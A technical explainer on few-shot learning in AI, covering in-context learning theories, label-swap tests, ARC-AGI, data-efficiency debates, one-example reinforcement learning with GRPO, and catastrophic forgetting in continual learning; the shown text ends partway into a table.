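A different explanation starts from the text that models train on. A biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that works out what kind of document it is reading will predict the next word better. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a prompt with examples triggers the same inference. If c stands for a possible task, then

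P(answer | prompt) = Σ_c P(answer | c, prompt) · P(c | prompt)

The model weighs the answer under each task by how probable that task is given the prompt. Each example changes these probabilities.

Suppose a prompt pairs countries with cities, and the task is either to name the capital or to name the largest city. Before any examples, the largest-city task is four times as likely as the capital task. If a country's capital and largest city differ, the text gives the city that fits the task with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If they are the same city, that answer is equally probable under both tasks. The query is Brazil, whose capital is Brasília and largest city is São Paulo.

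| Latest example | Odds, capital to largest city | Probability of the capital task | Probability of answering "Brasília" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:4 | 20% | 26% |
| France, Paris | 1:4 | 20% | 26% |
| Turkey, Ankara | 9:4 | 69% | 65% |
| Canada, Ottawa | 81:4 | 95% | 86% |

Paris fits both tasks, so the first example doesn't change the odds. Ankara and Ottawa are each nine times as probable under the capital task, so each multiplies the odds of that task by nine. Using France, Egypt and Japan as the three examples would have given no evidence about which task was meant. The examples also teach the model no geography, since it must already have learned that Brasília is the capital of Brazil.

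Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small networks and an artificial language whose documents came from five hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the networks had pre-trained on only one concept, and when the prompt used a concept outside the original five. This matches the theory, because a task that the model gives zero probability stays at zero however many examples follow. LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads, beat the transformers on these tests, so in-context learning doesn't require attention.

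Evidence also suggests that real language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites experiments that tested a property of Bayesian prediction. If the order of examples carries no information and a model adds examples drawn from its own predictions, its later predictions should stay the same on average. The language models' predictions did not. Inferring the task may still be a fair approximation of what they do.

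### A calculation that resembles training

Some tasks have no small list of candidates. In linear regression, the model gets pairs of numbers and must work out the slope that connects them, which could be anything. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one simplified attention layer can do the same calculation as one step of training on the examples. Starting from a slope of zero, a single gradient step on N examples gives the prediction

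ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Here x is the query, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and answer of example i, and η is the step size. The right-hand side sums the example answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the query, and attention computes sums of this form. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. This is what the rule "double the input" gives, so the layer has fitted the slope without any change to the model's weights.

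Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such layers on millions of random regression problems. The trained layers made nearly the same predictions as one gradient step with a well-chosen step size. This resembles MAML, except that the inner loop happens inside the network's ordinary computation. But their main experiments left out the softmax, a standard part of attention that turns scores into weights summing to one. Regression problems are also far simpler than a page of text. They expected the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

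The three explanations are compatible. Bayesian inference describes which answer the model should give, while induction heads and gradient steps are ways of computing an answer. A large model may well use different methods for different prompts.

### Recognizing a task or learning it

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognizes tasks it saw in training, and suspected that the answer varies from task to task. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) names these two abilities and tests them separately. Task recognition means identifying the task from the kinds of inputs and labels in the prompt, then relying on knowledge from pre-training. Task learning means learning from the examples how inputs map to labels.

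Giving the examples random labels tests recognition separately from learning. If the prompt pairs film reviews with "positive" and "negative" at random, the pairing contains no information, so a model that still classifies new reviews correctly has recognized the task. To test learning, the labels can be made meaningless instead. If the prompt labels positive reviews "foo" and negative reviews "bar" and doesn't describe the task, the model can learn which label goes with which kind of review only from the pairing.

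In a third test, researchers swap the labels, so that good reviews count as "negative" and bad ones as "positive". Suppose a model gets 90% right with ordinary labels. With swapped labels, it gets 10% if it ignores the swap, 50% if it guesses at random, and 90% if it fully adopts the new rule. A score near 50% can therefore mean either that the model partly follows the examples or that it is guessing at random.

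*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and found that small models ignored swapped labels in the examples, while large ones could follow them. The ability to use unrelated labels like "foo" and "bar" also grew mainly with size. Training models to follow instructions improved both abilities, but strengthened their reliance on the usual meaning of the labels more. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually performed significantly worse with swapped labels than with ordinary ones, even with as many examples as the prompt could hold.

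Two papers reach different conclusions about whether small models can learn swapped labels from examples in the prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that they cannot, but in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) all the models learned them, including some with little more than a billion weights. The test setup could explain part of the difference. In *Semantic Anchors*, the prompt still instructs the model to classify the sentiment of the review as positive or negative, and only the examples contradict this. A model therefore fails the test if it follows the instruction, which many users would want it to do.

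*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) shows how the scoring can mislead. When the answers were swapped, models that relied on the prompt alone struggled severely, and fine-tuned models did better. But with fewer than ten examples, the fine-tuned models were mostly guessing. They scored higher because the prompt-only models had solved the original problem, which made their answers wrong under the swapped rule. Combining the two methods, by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained examples, gave the best results.

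Even a model that passes the swapped test has learned only one bit of information from the prompt, which is that the labels are reversed. Its ability to tell a good review from a bad one comes from pre-training. Most few-shot successes of language models probably combine recognition and learning in this way. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces recognition and learning to different sets of attention heads, and the heads for learning appear to be more specific to each task.

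### Order, wording and choice of examples

In the calculation with capitals, the order of the examples makes no difference, because multiplying the odds by nine and by one gives the same result in either order. With language models, order can affect accuracy. In 2021, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues reported in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3's accuracy could range from near chance to near the best published results depending on the choice, format and order of the examples. Xie and colleagues also tested the effect of order in their small networks. They tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same set.

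Part of the cause is that GPT-3 favoured labels that were common in the prompt or came near its end. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by giving the model an input without content, such as "N/A", and dividing each label's probability for a real input by its probability for "N/A". Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for "N/A" and 0.6 for a review, so the review has made "positive" less probable. Dividing gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative", so the corrected answer is "negative".

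Newer models don't always benefit from examples. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes out long reasoning before it answers. In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek warned that examples in the prompt consistently lowered the model's performance and advised users simply to describe the problem. The 2025 tests with swapped labels show that wording also matters. A model may follow a rule when the labels are neutral but miss it when they are familiar words with the opposite meaning.

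Someone with only four labelled examples can't tell which of the 24 orders is best without more of them. Published scores often don't count the extra labelled examples used to choose a prompt. When Brown and colleagues had a separate set of labelled data, they used it to try several numbers of examples, then reported the test result for the best one. A user who can't do that will probably get somewhat lower accuracy. Running the same query with several orders shows whether the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong.

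### Prompts with hundreds of examples

GPT-3's input had room for at most about 100 short examples. Once models could process hundreds of thousands of tokens, researchers could put a training set's worth of examples in the prompt. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples and found large gains on many tasks. Enough examples could also override tendencies from pre-training, including the tendency to give labels their usual meaning.

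The Bayesian account suggests why a model might need so many examples to learn swapped labels. Suppose it starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 against the swap. If each example favours the swap by 9 to 1, five examples make the swap more probable than not. If the model treats each example as weak evidence, favouring the swap by only 1.1 to 1, it needs 97.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) that shuffling the examples matters less in long prompts than in short ones, although grouping examples with the same label together can reduce performance. Long prompts also take more compute to process, so fine-tuning is a serious alternative at several hundred examples.

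### Puzzles with a few examples each

François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from very little data. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in enclosed shapes or continuing a line until it hits an obstacle. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help.

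GPT-3 solved none of these puzzles, and in 2024 GPT-4o solved only about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computation. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder second version in March 2025, and the leading models at first scored below 10% on it. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the second version.

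Language models can therefore now learn a new abstract rule from three examples, which only people could do before, but the models draw on much more than those examples. The version of o3 that OpenAI tested had trained on most of the public practice puzzles, and reasoning models can write out and check many possible rules before they answer. People have advantages too, because the puzzles rely on ideas they have used since childhood, such as objects, symmetry and counting.

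### Whether AI needs a million times more data than people

Language models can learn from three examples, but Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, called them slow learners in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human total, and 200 trillion is a million times. Patel also points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce training material for each new professional skill.

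One reply is that a person doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, pre-training should be compared to evolution rather than childhood. Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution can't have stored a trained network in the genome, though it may have found a good learning procedure and good goals for it.

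His answer is right about the weights, but it doesn't show that the inherited part is small. It takes few bits to rule out most candidate rules, and even 1% of three gigabytes is 240 million bits. So a genome could rule out a great many ways of seeing the world before a child has any experience. Nobody knows how much of the genome does this.

Others object that Patel leaves out what people see and feel. He estimates that counting all the senses would bring the total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would narrow the gap considerably. But he doubts that sensory input explains the difference, because people born blind or deaf lack much of it and are just as intelligent.

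The brain is also larger than current models, if one connection between neurons counts as one weight, and larger models need less data. Patel uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study to argue that size isn't enough:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, while E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a model that makes the best use of its computing budget has a size term 0.82 times as large as its data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. It would need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to ten, which is much less than a million.

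The formula was fitted to the text-prediction errors of models trained in the usual way. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes instead training very oversized models at a high learning rate on small, carefully filtered datasets. If that works, the formula wouldn't apply to those models, but so far it is only a proposal. A commenter in *How does the human brain compare to deep learning* questions using text prediction as the measure, because people are terrible at predicting tokens and models are superhuman at it. Much of the data may therefore go into a skill that people never acquire and don't need.

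In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), a Hacker News discussion of Patel's essay, one commenter objects that Patel should have compared human learning with in-context learning, where a model can work from a few examples or even one. An adult learning a new programming language can already read, reason and program, and so can a pre-trained model that gets the manual in its prompt.

This answer is good for small skills but weaker for large ones. An adult remembers the language a month later and improves over years of work, while the model starts again from the manual each time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes Patel's point about present systems and accepts that AI learns less efficiently than people. It notes that models master an idea like the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, and that adding a handful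 of papers to the training data would not have the same effect. Forethought expects AI systems that do AI research to find a better learning algorithm, and argues that this algorithm would carry over to other fields, much as the one behind DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go.

### A measurement that could settle it

The two sides are partly answering different questions: how much data it takes to produce a generally capable learner, and how much more data that learner needs to pick up a new skill.

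To answer the first question, researchers can train a model on about 200 million tokens, Patel's estimate of how much language a person takes in, and compare its abilities with an adult's. A poor result wouldn't show whether the gap comes from evolution, the senses or the brain's learning method. Adding sound and video to the training data would test the role of the senses, and building in more assumptions about objects and people would test the role of evolution. Researchers can also keep people from using some of their prior knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this in 2018 by disguising the ladders, keys and enemies in a simple video game, which raised the time people needed to finish it from about two minutes to more than 20.

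Answering the second question requires a skill that is new to both people and the model, such as using an invented programming language with its own manual and exercises. Researchers would give experienced programmers and a pre-trained model the same material and corrections, and count how many exercises each needs to reach, say, 90% on unseen problems. They would test the model once with the exercises in its prompt and once with an empty prompt after fine-tuning it on the exercises. The course would have to take weeks to study, and the test would come a month later, without the manual.

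If the model needed about as many exercises as the programmers in both conditions, Patel would be wrong about new skills, however much pre-training it had needed. If it matched the programmers only while the material was in its prompt, and needed thousands of exercises to retain the skill in its weights, Patel would be right about lasting skills and the commenter would be right about temporary ones. The language would also have to be new to both groups, which researchers could check by testing them before the first lesson. A high score would mean that the skill was already there.

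## Reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem

Reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights, unlike examples in a prompt. It suits mathematics because a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one and set the reward to 1 or 0, so the reward doesn't have to be learned from people's judgements. This kind of training normally uses thousands of problems, but Wang, Yang and colleagues used only one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025).

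### Grading answers against each other

Their algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write several different answers to the same problem. A program checks each answer, and GRPO compares its reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Aᵢ is called the advantage of answer i. Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

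Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so GRPO reinforces correct answers most strongly when they are rare.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) A problem therefore provides a signal only while the model solves it some of the time.

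GRPO also limits how far one round of training can move the model. If ρ is an answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, training maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits and ε is commonly 0.2. Once a good answer has become 20% more probable, raising it further brings no benefit in that round. Wang and colleagues added a term that keeps the model close to its original version and another, the entropy term, that encourages varied answers.

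### A problem about a sail

In the main example, the wind's pressure on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The task is to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The constant is 4/(2 × 8³) = 1/256, so the cube of the speed is 2,048 and the speed is about 12.7 miles per hour. The dataset's answer of 12.8 is slightly wrong.

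The untrained model could nearly always get as far as the cube root. Of 128 sampled answers, 58% were 12.7 and 6% were 12.8, the rewarded answer. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with eight answers to each, or 1,024 attempts. At first, each group of eight had about a 40% chance of containing a rewarded answer.

The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent. Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama is Meta's. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

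| Model | Before training | After the sail problem | After 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B version trained on R1's reasoning | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

A geometry problem worked slightly better than the sail problem. Training on it raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on all 1,209 problems. Training on 7,500 problems gave an average of 36.7% on the six benchmarks, compared with 35.7% for the geometry problem.

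To find promising problems, Wang and colleagues first trained on all 1,209 and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. Someone who had only one problem couldn't do this, but the choice of problem mattered little. Most of the problems they tried raised the model's MATH-500 score by about 30 points or more, including some from the middle and bottom of the ranking, and a problem from one branch of mathematics also helped with the others. More seriously, they reported scores from the saved version of each model that did best on the test benchmarks, which makes all the trained scores somewhat too high. The method also saves no computation, since the model still makes as many attempts as it would when training on many problems.

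### Improvement after the problem is solved

The model solved the sail problem almost every time before step 100, but its average benchmark score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With the geometry problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

Some training signal remains because the entropy term keeps the answers varied, and a few are still wrong. If accuracy is 99.5%, about 4% of the groups of eight answers contain an error, or about five of the 128 groups in each step. A single wrong answer in a group has an advantage of −2.65. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model tries new ways of reasoning while training on the solved problem penalizes those that lead to errors, but they haven't tested this rigorously. Without the entropy term, performance improved little after step 150.

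Overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts at the same problem. The model's answers to the sail problem then mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. Its answers to the test problems remained readable, and it still scored 74% on MATH-500.

### One problem for several sciences

In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (January 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues designed a problem to improve a model's reasoning in several sciences at once. They had leading language models write about 500 problems combining physics, chemistry and biology, and chose the one that required the widest range of mathematical skills. The task is to calculate how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The solver has to work out the number of bonds from the DNA sequence, convert the energy per mole into energy per bond,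 and calculate a photon's energy from its wavelength.

The official answer is two, which the models had agreed on. But two photons supply about 0.25% too little energy using the problem's numbers, so the strict answer is three. As with the sail problem, the training worked even though the answer was slightly wrong.

The table compares the effect on Qwen2.5-7B with that of about 8,000 ordinary mathematics problems. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

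| Subject | Before training | 8,000 mathematics problems | The DNA problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.4 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| Physics | 4.4 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Chemistry | 4.4 | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Biology | 5.1 | 31.4 | 54.2 |

These gains probably overstate how much better the model became at science. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, guessing would give 25%, but the model scored 13.1% before training and 21.3% after training on the DNA problem. Scores below chance suggest that many responses didn't contain a valid choice. On the full version of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the untrained model scored 30.3%. Training on the DNA problem still helped more than training on the 8,000 mathematics problems, raising the score to 37.6% rather than 31.7%, but the gain was much smaller than the table suggests.

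### How much of the gain is better formatting

The single training problem is about a sail and contains no number theory, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge behind its higher scores. Training partly improved how reliably the model put its final answer in the marked box that the benchmarks expect. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did this for only 60% of MATH-500 problems, and it often repeated itself until it reached its output limit.

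Wang and colleagues therefore tried rewarding any boxed answer to the sail problem, right or wrong. This raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the reward required the listed answer. Formatting can account for about 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of the average gain on the six benchmarks. Even training for 20 steps with only the entropy term and no reward raised the MATH-500 score to 63.4%.

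Putting the sail problem in the prompt, along with a solution the model had written itself, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500 without changing any weights. Training raised it to 79.2%, only about four points higher than the prompt did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training that is said to improve reasoning should at least beat such prompts, which require no training.

### Random and wrong rewards

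Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to a single problem | 26.0 |
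| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

GRPO can push a model in a consistent direction even when a coin toss decides the reward. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the clipping limits. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, and within the limits these pushes cancel on average. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. After a fall of more than 20%, it does the opposite.

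Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate the effect with two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so its probability can be corrected in either direction. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so only the upward correction remains. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do.

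One such tendency is writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training on random or wrong rewards. Before training, its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without code 28.0%. If those two rates stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would add about eight percentage points to accuracy, and using code every time would add 11.5. Training on random rewards added 21.4, so other changes must have contributed, probably including better formatting.

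### Benchmark problems in the training text

Another possible explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during pre-training. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a set published after Qwen2.5's release. MATH-500 therefore very likely leaked into Qwen's pre-training data, as did parts of two other competition benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used.

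Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions at random, which the model couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily on these, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding errors quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that random rewards help on MATH-500 mainly by bringing out memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this with an analysis of which of the model's layers cause the switch from reasoning to recall. But the arithmetic experiment differs from MATH-500 in other ways. It gave partial credit for near misses, and a change of method can't help as much with long calculations.

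Leakage doesn't explain all of the gain from training on one problem. Wu and colleagues found almost no memorization of Minerva Math, a set of university science problems, but training on the sail problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that set from 11.0% to 27.9%. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rewarding any boxed answer raised the Minerva Math score from 8.1% to 22.1%, while rewarding the listed answer raised it to 29.8%. This 7.7-point difference is some of the best evidence that training on one problem can improve more than formatting and recall.

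### A few decisions the untrained model wouldn't make

If training only brings out existing ability, an untrained model should be able to find the same answers given enough attempts. In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B before and after ordinary GRPO training on thousands of problems. On 120 problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model found the right answer at least once on 61.6% of the problems, and the trained model did so on 61.4%.

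They also had the untrained model write the answers, but replaced its next token with the trained model's choice whenever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the untrained model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. Later choices were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Training seems, among other things, to improve the timing of these checks.

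These results favour the view that training mostly brings out existing ability, but they don't prove it. Some of the right answers in 256 attempts may be lucky guesses. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, Qwen trained with correct rewards also outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, although 16 attempts may be too few to show what that model could do. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model did, but Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't show whether training creates new lines of reasoning.

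Whether a model has learned anything new matters less to someone who can't check its answers. That person can't pick out one correct answer from 256 attempts, so a model becomes useful to them when it is usually right the first time.

### Which models benefit

The large gains from one problem are mostly limited to Qwen models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.5 points on average from the sail problem, and its performance usually began to decline within 200 steps. When Shao and colleagues repeated the one-problem training on ten models, it worked well on Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math but, with few exceptions, not on Llama or on OLMo, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Random and wrong rewards also helped mainly the Qwen models, and the OLMo models improved significantly only when the rewards were correct. Training on the DNA problem raised Qwen3-8B's average from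 25.1% to 34.9%.

Llama models can learn mathematics this way if they get more problems. Zhang and colleagues raised Llama-3.2-3B from 46% to 59% on MATH-500 with their ordinary training set. Li and colleagues tried the DNA problem on OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra pre-training on long reasoning texts. Its MATH-500 score rose from 8.6% to 14.0%, while training on 8,000 mathematics problems raised it to 73.0%. None of these experiments used a model with more than 14 billion weights, so they don't show whether one problem would help today's much larger models as much.

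## Adding new classes and skills without losing old ones

A model that has learned one new task usually has to learn another later. A wildlife camera that recognizes 60 animals may need to recognize a deer species that has just arrived in the area, and a company may want its language model to use new software. Retraining on all the old and new data would work, but it is expensive, and the old data may be gone. Incremental learning, also called continual learning, means adding classes or skills one after another without full retraining. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys what it learned before.

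### Why new training overwrites old

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, such as 3 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly, and then on 17 problems involving two. After a single pass through the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. Its performance at first got worse even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

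A network uses the same weights for different tasks, so training on a new task can change its answers on an old one. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂. The old task has one example, with inputs (1, 0) and answer 1, and training on it sets a to 1 and leaves b at 0. The new task has one example, with inputs (1, 1) and answer 3. The model predicts 1, which is 2 too low. Both inputs are 1, so training raises each weight by the same amount, to a = 2 and b = 1. The model now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old example has changed from 1 to 2.

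The setting a = 1, b = 2 would have been right for both examples. Training didn't find it because the old example no longer counted towards the error.

### Protecting the important weights

In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for the old task. Training on the new task then minimizes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

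L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates how much weight i matters for the old task. It is the squared gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to that weight, averaged over old examples. If small changes to a weight hardly affect the old answers, Fᵢ is close to zero and the weight can change with little penalty.

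In the example above, b has no effect on the old answer because its input is zero, so F is zero for b and positive for a. The penalty holds a at 1, and training raises b to 2, which solves both tasks. The method needs no old examples during the new training, only two stored numbers per weight.

Real networks rarely have weights that are completely free to change. If a weight matters for both tasks, the penalty forces a compromise between them, and after many tasks little capacity is left for new ones. Fᵢ also captures only the effect of small changes from the old values, so it becomes less accurate as the weights move away from them.

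### Keeping old examples or averages

Another remedy, called replay, is to keep some old examples and mix them into the new training data. iCaRL, a method that Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues published in 2017, stores pictures whose average embedding is close to the average of their whole class. During training, an extra loss term keeps the network's outputs for old classes near their earlier values. iCaRL assigns a new picture to the class whose stored pictures have the nearest average embedding. Its memory has a fixed size, so with room for 2,000 pictures, it can store 200 per class for ten classes but only 20 per class for 100. Privacy rules may also forbid a hospital from keeping old pictures.

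A third remedy is to freeze the network after its initial training. A new class then needs only the average embedding of its examples, as in a Prototypical Network. In *Few-shot Class-Incremental Learning via Generative Co-Memory Regularization*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) store each class's average as 768 numbers, or about three megabytes for 1,000 classes. They also train a small classifier on top of the frozen network and include the stored averages in each round of training so that the classifier keeps labelling the old classes correctly.

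Freezing the network prevents overwriting, but it also stops the network from learning distinctions that its initial training didn't require. Accuracy on old classes can still fall, because a picture of an old class may lie closer to the average of a new class than to the average of its own.

### Five new classes at a time

In few-shot class-incremental learning, each new class comes with only a handful of examples. Xiaoyu Tao and colleagues set out the standard test in 2020. On miniImageNet, the network first trains on 60 classes with 500 pictures each. Each of the next eight rounds adds five classes with five pictures per class, and the network gets only that round's 25 pictures. It must then sort test pictures into all the classes it has trained on so far, without being told which round a picture's class came from. By the end, it has trained on 100 classes, with only 200 pictures in total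 for the last 40.

CIFAR-100, a set of even smaller colour photographs, has the same schedule. Khan, Al-Atrash and Ayub (2026) compared several ways of training on it in *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over all the classes introduced so far.

| Training after the first 60 classes | 60 classes | 65 classes | 100 classes |
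|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4 | 51.4 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning with five stored pictures per class | 81.1 | 72.8 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuning with all earlier pictures | 81.4 | 76.5 | 50.5 |
| Selective backpropagation | 82.7 | 78.4 | 57.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning ends at 1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 100 classes. Storing five pictures per class prevents most of this loss. Keeping every earlier picture adds only 5.5 points more, so much of the remaining loss must have causes other than missing old data. The test gets harder with every added class, and the model trains on five pictures of a new class alongside 500 of an old one.

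Khan and colleagues propose selective backpropagation, which reserves separate weights for each round of classes. The first 60 classes get 85% of the weights in each layer. Each later round gets just under 2%, and these weights stay frozen afterwards. The unassigned weights get new random values at the start of every pass through the data, so the network can't learn to rely on them. Without this step, accuracy in the first round of new classes fell from 82.6% to 1.9%.

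On miniImageNet, iCaRL ends at 17% accuracy, and the method that Tao and colleagues introduced with the test ends at 24%. *Breaking Forgetting* (Kang, Qian and Lu, 2025) reports that the best methods had reached about 60% by 2025. Its own method changes no weights after the first 60 classes, so overwriting can't explain why its accuracy still falls from 84.9% to 60.1%. The method supplements the five pictures of each new class with images that a generator draws from a language model's description of the class. The generator trained only on pictures of the first 60 classes, but the language model uses knowledge about the new class from its pre-training.

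Bao and colleagues reached 59.9% with a network pre-trained on unlabelled pictures from ImageNet. miniImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so this network had probably already seen pictures of the classes that were meant to be new. This may have helped only a little, since a smaller network without this pre-training reached 58.5%.

### How an average can hide a failure

All these scores are averages over all classes, most of which are old. If a model gets 80% right on 60 old classes and 20% right on 40 new ones, its average is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56%. That would be a good score on this benchmark, even though the model gets most pictures of the new classes wrong. *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning from an Open-Set Perspective* (2022) gives a more extreme example. A model that makes no errors on 60 old classes and learns nothing about the first five new ones still averages 92.3%.

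Researchers therefore often report the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the accuracy on old classes and b the accuracy on new ones. It is 32% for accuracies of 80% and 20%, and zero if either accuracy is zero. The table shows final accuracies on CIFAR-100 from *Latest Advancements Towards Catastrophic Forgetting under Data Scarcity* (2025) and the two kinds of average calculated from them.

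| Method | 60 old classes | 40 new classes | Overall average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
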